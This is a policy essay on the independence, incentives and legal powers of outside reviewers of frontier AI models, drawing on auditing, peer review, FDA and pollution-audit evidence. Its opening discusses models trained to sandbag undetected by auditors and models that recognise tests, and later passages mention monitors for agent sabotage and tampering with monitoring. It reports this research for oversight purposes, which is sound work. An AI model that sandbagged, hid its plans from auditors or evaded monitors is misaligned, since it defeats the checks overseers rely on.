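Even an accurate score in an auditing game may not predict how well a reviewer judges real models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models may be harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident. Their models were trained directly to sandbag, so the auditors couldn't catch them by reading their plans in the chain of thought. Real sandbagging models that reason about their strategy might be easier to detect, or harder if they adapt to the auditors' methods.

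Evaluators have similar doubts about tests of models in general. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said results vary for more reasons when a test covers several interacting agents instead of one model. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching.

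METR worried that Claude Opus 4.6 could recognise tests. It also doubted that a small survey of Anthropic's own employees, which was Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to work alone, would reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR noted too that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

Some conclusions are better supported than others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do it to further a very long-term goal. A reviewer may therefore be reliable on one claim in a safety case and do little better than guessing on another.

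METR's complaint about predictions suggests an inexpensive check on reviewers. Before a release, each reviewer could list some long tasks it expects the model to complete and some it expects the model to fail, and other people could test these predictions after the launch. Like Cooke's calibration questions, this would test skill on ordinary matters rather than on catastrophes. But it would use the real model instead of one with a planted flaw.

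### What is a reviewer in a position to find?

Until somebody measures reviewers' success rates, outsiders can at least ask what evidence a reviewer had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
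|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internal workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
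| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections; several separately chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

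An AAL-1 audit can support a statement such as "in three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack". At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests, so they can also say whether the company ran them as described and followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, they can confirm that there were no secret training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

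In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

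The agreements on embedded evaluators, such as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, came later and meet some of the conditions for AAL-2.

The levels measure a reviewer's opportunity to find problems, not the reviewer's skill. An auditor with complete access may still overlook something important, as the UK institute's game suggests. But limited access restricts what even a skilled reviewer can find. An AAL-1 reviewer might judge 80% of ordinary cases correctly and still have almost no chance of noticing that a developer had hidden a dangerous model. Five such reviewers would probably all approve the release. AAL-4 addresses this by requiring checks from several teams that don't depend on the same sources. AAL-3 still assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

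Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct finding, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. For example, auditors may correctly find that a company's best-known product is safe but not examine a riskier internal model. The company may also give the product a new tool after the audit. The findings can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change.

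### What can we learn when two committees judge the same case?

Other fields have measured how consistently expert panels decide. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, which used 170 of 1,678 papers. The organisers divided the reviewers at random and the senior members by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The conference accepted a paper if either committee approved it, a "1 of 2" rule.

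The 2021 experiment covered 882 papers. Both committees accepted 99 papers and both rejected 462, but they disagreed about 203. The authors withdrew the other 118. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), this 23.0% disagreement rate was about a third lower than if the committees had accepted the same share of papers at random. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time. They agreed even less about the best papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

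Some of these disagreements were close calls. The rate falls to 16.0% if disagreements don't include cases where one committee marked a paper as borderline and the other's decision was only slightly different. Committees may also have differed about what makes a good paper, much as reviewers of AI models may differ about how much risk is acceptable.

If every paper deserved either acceptance or rejection, one committee was wrong about each of the 203 disputed papers. The two committees made 1,528 decisions on the papers that their authors didn't withdraw, so at least 13% of those decisions were wrong. The experiment can't show how many more were wrong, because both committees may have made the same mistake on papers where they agreed.

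If two reviewers disagree about a release, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. If their errors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of releases. They would also agree on 68% if each were right only 20% of the time.

### Is a regulator's decision a good test of its advisers?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on some drugs before it decides whether to approve them. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared the votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's decisions. Within a year, the FDA had approved 127 of the 149 new drugs with a positive vote (85%) and 8 of the 66 with a negative vote (12%).

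These figures don't show that the committees were right 86% of the time. The FDA hears the vote before it decides, so a high rate of agreement may only mean that the agency follows its advisers, whether or not their advice is good. Misleading trial data from the company could also lead the committee and the agency to the same wrong conclusion.

A later approval doesn't prove that a negative vote was wrong either. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. In nearly two years, a company may have run another trial, so the committee may have been right about the evidence it had. Similarly, if a developer repairs a model after a reviewer rejects it, a later approval doesn't prove that the rejection was wrong.

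The agency also decides when to ask for advice. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review that covers Daval and colleagues' study, notes that the FDA consulted committees less often over time. The agency usually didn't consult them again before approving a drug they had voted against. Advisers will look less competent than they are if an agency or a developer mostly asks them about difficult cases, and more competent if it mostly asks about easy ones.

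Reviewers of AI models could still adopt some of these methods. FDA advisory committees vote before the agency decides, and members then publicly explain their votes. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* used almost 15 years of these explanations to study how often members of a cancer-drug committee struggled to choose between yes and no. Similar records for AI releases would let researchers compare a reviewer's reasons with what people later learned about the model, even if no catastrophe occurred.

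The duplicate reviews used at NeurIPS are harder to run for frontier models, because there are few releases and few organisations qualified to judge them. NeurIPS could compare hundreds of decisions in one year, while a panel for frontier models might have only a handful. The panel could get more comparisons by having two teams check the same individual claims. For example, each team could separately judge whether a developer's monitors would catch sabotage by the developer's own AI agents. Engineers could then plant sabotage attempts to find out which team, if either, was right.

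## How do payment, selection and shared duty affect what reviewers report?

Auditing games test whether reviewers can find a flaw. But even a skilled reviewer may keep quiet about one if the company under review is paying them and could hire someone else next time. Reviewers may also search less carefully if they know four other organisations are searching too.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

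Much of the best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they choose and pay. The system had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

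Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different terms would make auditors more honest. Before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

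The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

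Under the old system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limits, but only 56% of the re-check readings were. Unless pollution changed a lot between visits, the auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that were over the limit. In the example, each reviewer passes only 20% of unacceptable releases. If five reviewers each passed 65% of them, a majority vote would stop only about 24%, even if the reviewers' errors were independent.

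The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants with the new terms, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged less water pollution. Limiting the influence of a few extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the pollution limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for large violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest reports. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off. More honest reviews of AI models might have little effect if a bad report has no such consequences.

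Each plant under the new terms got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe an independently assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the auditor's work, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned independently. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped by itself, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

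### Trying reviewers until one approves

If a developer can take a rejected model to another reviewer and needs only one approval, the rule is effectively "1 of n". Suppose the developer tries up to three reviewers, each of whom approves 20% of unacceptable releases. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves an unacceptable release is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. Shared errors reduce this chance, because the second and third reviewers are more likely to spot what the first spotted. With a latent correlation of 0.5, it is about 39%.

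Approval is also weaker evidence that a release is acceptable when the developer can keep trying reviewers until one approves. If one release in ten is unacceptable, a release approved by a single reviewer has a 2.7% chance of being unacceptable. If the developer may have tried up to three independent reviewers, the chance is 5.2%. But if the public learns that two reviewers rejected the release before a third approved it, the chance rises to 31%, the same as after a single rejection. Requiring developers to disclose every review they commission would therefore remove much of the advantage of trying several reviewers, provided that somebody acts on the rejections.

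A developer that already knows which reviewers are lenient can choose one without failing a review first. Clive Lennox looked for this behaviour among British companies in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000). Nobody can observe the opinion that a company avoided, so he used a statistical model to estimate what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. The model predicted that the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often, which suggests that they had shopped successfully for favourable ones.

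Evidence on credit ratings is similar. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that complex securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. One possible explanation is that their issuers picked the most generous agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

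AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that under several proposals to regulate AI through licensed private verifiers, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

### Relying on other reviewers

When several reviewers share a job, each has less reason to do it well. Suppose a careful review makes a reviewer right 80% of the time and a quick one only 60%. With one reviewer, careful work makes the decision 20 percentage points more accurate. If five reviewers decide by majority, one reviewer's vote matters only when the other four split evenly. Four careful reviewers split evenly in about 15% of cases, so the fifth reviewer's extra work makes the panel only about 3 points more accurate. The fifth reviewer does all of that extra work but would share any blame with the other four.

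If all five reviewers do quick reviews, the majority is right 68% of the time, which is worse than one careful reviewer. The temptation to do a quick review weakens as colleagues become careless, because they split evenly more often and the remaining reviewer's vote then decides the outcome. If the other four do quick reviews, the fifth can raise the majority's accuracy by about 7 percentage points by working carefully.

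The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure. Guards may shirk because they expect others to be watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel well protected. Each new guard could also be an insider who helps thieves. Reviewers of AI models could cause similar problems. An evaluator might skip a test because it assumes a government institute has run it. A developer might release a riskier model because five organisations have looked at it. Every team with access to an unreleased model also gives thieves another possible way to steal it.

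Financial auditing provides some evidence on shared duty, because some countries have required two audit firms to sign a joint opinion on a company's accounts. In a theoretical paper, *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) showed that pairing a big firm with a small one can lower the quality of the audit evidence, because one firm can free-ride on the other's work.

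Studies of actual audits have reached different conclusions. *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues, 2012) found that Swedish companies with joint audits had more cautious accounts and fewer signs of manipulated profits. But these companies had chosen joint audits, and may have been more careful to begin with. Such choices affect the comparison less in Denmark, which required joint audits of listed companies until 2005. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found that joint audits there cost more but were not clearly better. These studies measure quality indirectly, for instance by looking for unusual adjustments to profits, so they could have missed a benefit.

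A panel reviewing an AI model can make free-riding harder by publishing separate verdicts instead of a joint one. If each reviewer also lists the tests it ran and the records it read, readers can see who did the work.

### Who pays for AI evaluators?

METR, Transluce and Apollo Research have different policies on payment. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no payment for assessing the risks of frontier models, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free use of their models.

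Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and temporary workspace. Free computing is much less of a conflict of interest than a fee, because it goes into the work instead of the organisation's budget. But an evaluator that couldn't afford to run its tests without it would still depend on the developer.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, and says it generally asks for market rates until better ways of paying evaluators exist. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and excludes staff from any evaluation in which they have a financial interest.

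These rules prevent a developer from paying Apollo for a particular answer, but the developer can still decide not to hire Apollo again. Auditors in Gujarat had the same reason to please their clients. This incentive doesn't show that Apollo's reports are biased, and Apollo has more to lose than those auditors did, because it publishes research under its name that other experts can criticise.

An organisation that takes no money from developers may still employ people with a personal stake in one. Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that some evaluators are likely to come from AI companies and may own shares they can't sell for some time. Evaluators may also hope for a job at a company they are reviewing.

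METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. She has written that she sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. When she left, she also signed an agreement with a clause against disparaging OpenAI. Lawyers later told her the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Such a clause could still discourage a more cautious person from publishing criticism.

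An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its cooperation to get access. METR reviews the same companies repeatedly. According to METR's *Updates*, between 20 October and 5 November 2026 it published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and an account of tests of OpenAI's monitoring. A developer that disliked a review could make the next one harder.

METR has been unusually open about this pressure. For its 2026 report on AI agents inside four companies, it let companies withdraw silently any time before they approved the release of non-public information about themselves. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR was finding. Silent withdrawal could have the same effect as shopping for a reviewer, since only findings acceptable to the companies would reach the public.

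METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the decision to offer this option and made it slower to object to redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. Still, if a group with no financial tie to a developer makes such allowances, refusing payment is clearly not enough to make a reviewer independent.

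### What can a standard for evaluators achieve?

A shared standard might help evaluators resist this pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has published one called AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the network's public launch, where it would release a standard for independent evaluations. According to METR's *Careers*, METR contributed to AEF-1.

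AEF-1 covers the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. Transluce has promised to use it in its final report on OpenAI to document the conditions its staff worked under. Time is an important condition, and SecureBio was short of it when it examined Astra.

Such disclosure would improve on common practice. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit crucial context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the models. It proposes that auditors report six kinds of information. The table gives examples of what readers might want to know about a pilot like Transluce's.

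| Information | Questions a reader might ask |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Who did the work? Do any of them own shares in the developer, or have they worked there? |
| Evaluation scope | Which models and tests did they examine, and which did they leave out? |
| Methodology | How did they choose which transcripts to read? |
| Resource access | What did they ask to see, and what did the developer refuse? Who paid for the computing? |
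| Process integrity | Could the developer influence the methods or remove findings? |
| Review mechanisms | Did anyone else check the analysis? |

A standard for working conditions can also make it harder for developers to shop for reviewers. If all qualified evaluators insist on enough time and the right to explain the limits of their work, a developer can't get easier terms elsewhere. But a voluntary standard doesn't stop a new firm from offering a faster, less demanding review. In Gujarat, competition of this kind pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly.

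Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A reader who learns that the developer chose and paid the reviewer still doesn't know whether the review would have been harsher if someone else had chosen and paid them.

### Would Gujarat's reforms work for AI?

*Pooled funding* would separate a reviewer's income from the company it reviews. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the reviewers. They calculated in 2025 that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million if it contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Even $10 million would fund ten reviews at $1 million each.

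An independent nonprofit would run the fund and take advice from industry and civil society. Reviewers would have a protected way to report attempted interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie also want reviewers who work with a single company to rotate after a set period. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite a three-year limit, which suggests that rotation wouldn't be enough by itself.

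One weakness of the plan is that the fund would get most of its money from AI companies. The developers' Frontier Model Forum would also help to start it. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers themselves raised the money to pay the auditors. No company could punish a reviewer directly, but the largest contributors could threaten to leave if the fund kept choosing reviewers they disliked. A compulsory levy would prevent that.

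*Random assignment* is harder to copy for frontier models because fewer organisations have the skill to review them, and those reviewers are more specialised than Gujarat's auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all took standard measurements. If only two organisations could assess a claim about a model, and one was right 80% of the time and the other 60%, choosing between them at random would give an average accuracy of 70%, compared with 80% from always choosing the better one.

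This is a strong objection to choosing reviewers at random, but a much weaker one to taking the choice away from developers. A fund or regulator could pick the most skilled reviewer for each claim, and use a lottery only when several were equally good. Organisers can also change the incentives without finding new reviewers. In Gujarat, the same firms reported more honestly under different terms.

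Re-checks would be especially useful for AI because many reviews involve work that somebody else can repeat. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests or reread a sample of the transcripts. This would take much less skilled labour than a second full review and would discourage reviewers from cutting corners in the hope that others had done the work.

Random re-checks are more likely to catch a reviewer who lies often than one who tells a single important lie. If each finding has a 20% chance of being re-checked, and a re-check always exposes a false finding, a reviewer who invents ten findings has an 89% chance of being caught, while one who invents a single finding has a 20% chance. Organisers should therefore always re-check the few findings on which a release depends, and choose at random among the rest.

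Paying reviewers for accuracy also requires care. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutants again, but nobody can directly measure whether a model has hidden aims. If a second team relied on the same misleading tests as the first, paying the first team a bonus for matching the second team's answer would reward a shared mistake. The bonus would be safer on questions with known answers, such as whether the reviewer noticed sabotage attempts that engineers had planted.

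None of these reforms protects a reviewer from losing access. Even if a fund paid METR and another body assigned its work, a developer could still refuse to let METR's staff in. A multi-year agreement would give a reviewer some security, but the developer could decline to renew it after a harsh report. Developers could keep shutting reviewers out unless they had a legal duty to admit them.

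## Which laws and proposals would give several parties a say in releases?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires outside reviewers to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. Some laws require developers to publish how they manage risks, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would go further. The table compares the main agreements, laws and bills.

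| Scheme | Who reviews, and who picks them | Before release? | Can they block it? | If they disagree with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | An internal team, an outside evaluator and a board committee; the developer picks all three | No set time | No | The board committee is supposed to get problems fixed |
| Executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Federal agencies | Yes, for up to 30 days | No | The developer decides |
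| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission and its experts; under the Code, also evaluators the developer picks | The Code's evaluators, usually | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | The Commission decides, and courts can review its decision |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new state office | No | No | The state can seek penalties for breaches |
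| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An auditor and a licensed verifier; the developer picks both | Not necessarily | Only the Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophe is imminent | The verifier gives a written opinion |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The National Security Agency | Yes, for 30 to 60 days | Usually | The developer must generally follow the agency's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Department of Homeland Security | No, after an incident | It can order a shutdown | The department decides |

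### Voluntary reviews and disclosure laws

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

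The outside evaluator has the narrow task of assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Controls can operate as intended and still be inadequate. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, so favourable reports on two companies might rest on quite different tests. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards.

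Federal agencies can review a model before its release under an executive order of 2 June, but only if the developer agrees. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, agencies get up to 30 days with the model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. A secret review may still persuade a developer, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer ignored it.

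State laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). New York's similar RAISE Act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to implement the law, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate.

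Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits, but the auditors will check whether a developer followed its own safeguards. If a developer's framework required only two days of testing, an auditor who confirmed that the tests took two days would find the developer fully compliant.

The EU AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers, mostly for use once a model is on the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a danger, but the Commission decides how to respond.

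The Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, as NPR notes. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, does commit them to using independent external evaluators. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and developers that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. The second exemption could matter a lot because there are so few evaluators.

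### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The most detailed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own published frameworks. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether their safeguards and governance are good enough.

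The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a weapon. The bill doesn't specify how much benefit offsets a given harm, so two verifiers could agree about how dangerous a model is and still reach opposite verdicts. The department must approve a verifier's methods before licensing it, and could use that step to reduce such differences.

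Verifiers would have much better access than most outside reviewers have now. Developers would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including systems used for internal deployment. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favourable finding. They would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it.

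If a verifier reports that a company's monitors are too weak, the company has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is enough. If the verifier still isn't satisfied, the company can probably release the model anyway. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix such weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

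If a verifier concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend a model's development, internal use or release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary can renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

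The secretary must consult the department's head of AI security but can overrule that official. So one political appointee could stop a model, which verifiers could not do even if they all objected. The department can order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, but the bill sets no voting rule for cases where the two assessments differ.

The developer would choose its verifier, which creates the incentive problems described in the previous section. The bill also creates an opposing incentive, because a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it shows that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a good reason to report even trivial doubts. But the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.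 A careless verifier might therefore lose its licence, but it wouldn't have to compensate the victims.

The bill is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November. On 19 November Trahan outlined changes that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Those changes would close the gap Fathom identified, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

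A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and may prefer to start again with a stricter bill.

### Would the government license releases?

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licensing system. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after following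 the agency's recommendations.

If the government misses the deadline, the developer can go ahead with the release, whereas under a k-of-n rule a missing verdict counts as a missing approval. Treating a missed deadline as permission protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it would also let through models that an understaffed agency hadn't finished testing.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He may be right about weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But the bill relies on one agency's judgement, and its list of risks doesn't include a model with hidden aims of its own.

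Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing companies instead of individual releases. Broadband Breakfast reports that AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and that Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would also undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release. A ten-year charter would cover many models, so the tests would have to provide most of the protection for any one release.

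The AI Kill Switch Act would apply later, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The bill also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the Secretary of Commerce the only federal official able to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

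### Private verifiers, insurers and standing boards

Other proposals give the decision to bodies outside government.

| Proposal | Who reviews, and who picks them | Before release? | Can they block it? | How disagreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | Private organisations that the government licenses; the developer usually picks one | Depends on the law | Usually not, but a certificate may help the developer in court | The government can revoke a poor verifier's licence |
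| Compulsory insurance | Insurers that the developer approaches | Yes, if the law requires cover before release | Yes, if no insurer will offer cover | The developer can change the model or try another insurer |
| Standing oversight board | Members chosen by the board itself | Depends on its remit | Yes, where its decisions are binding | The board publishes its reasons, and the developer must respond |
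| Coordinated pausing | Developers, or an auditor they share | Yes, when a model fails its tests | Yes, if the developers keep to the scheme | Work resumes when safeguards reach an agreed level |

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the first of these ideas *regulatory markets*. The government decides what safety results it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires developers to buy oversight from one of them. AI Frontiers summarises the argument: legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules soon become outdated, whereas private regulators could keep up with the technology, and competition should make them improve their methods.

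A Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. California's SB 813 proposed to protect developers from liability if they met the standards of a body accredited by the state's attorney general. AI Frontiers counted the bill as failed, though reports about its fate conflict. Another California bill, AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors.

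Licensing five verifiers doesn't give all five a say in a release if the developer needs a certificate from only one. The developer can keep approaching verifiers in private until one approves, unless the law makes it disclose every attempt.

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law and AI also published, proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to look carefully. If the law required insurance before release, insurers would have a veto, because a developer that none of them would insure couldn't release its model.

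Insurance works less well for the largest risks. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, but the policy covers only the first $10 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million, so it might charge a premium that a large developer would hardly notice. The expected damage is $50 million, and nearly all of it would fall on people outside the contract. Insurers also have few past catastrophes to help them estimate such a chance. Insurance seems better suited to fraud, data breaches and other harms common enough to produce claims every year.

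A standing board would have more time to build expertise than a panel that meets for one release. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Yoshino and Lemos, two members of the board that reviews Meta's decisions about social media posts, recommend something similar for AI. They want the developer to fund the board irrevocably, and members to serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. The board would publish its reasons and distinguish binding decisions from advice, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. They argue that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short of this because its governing agreement isn't public and shareholders can override it in ways that few people understand.

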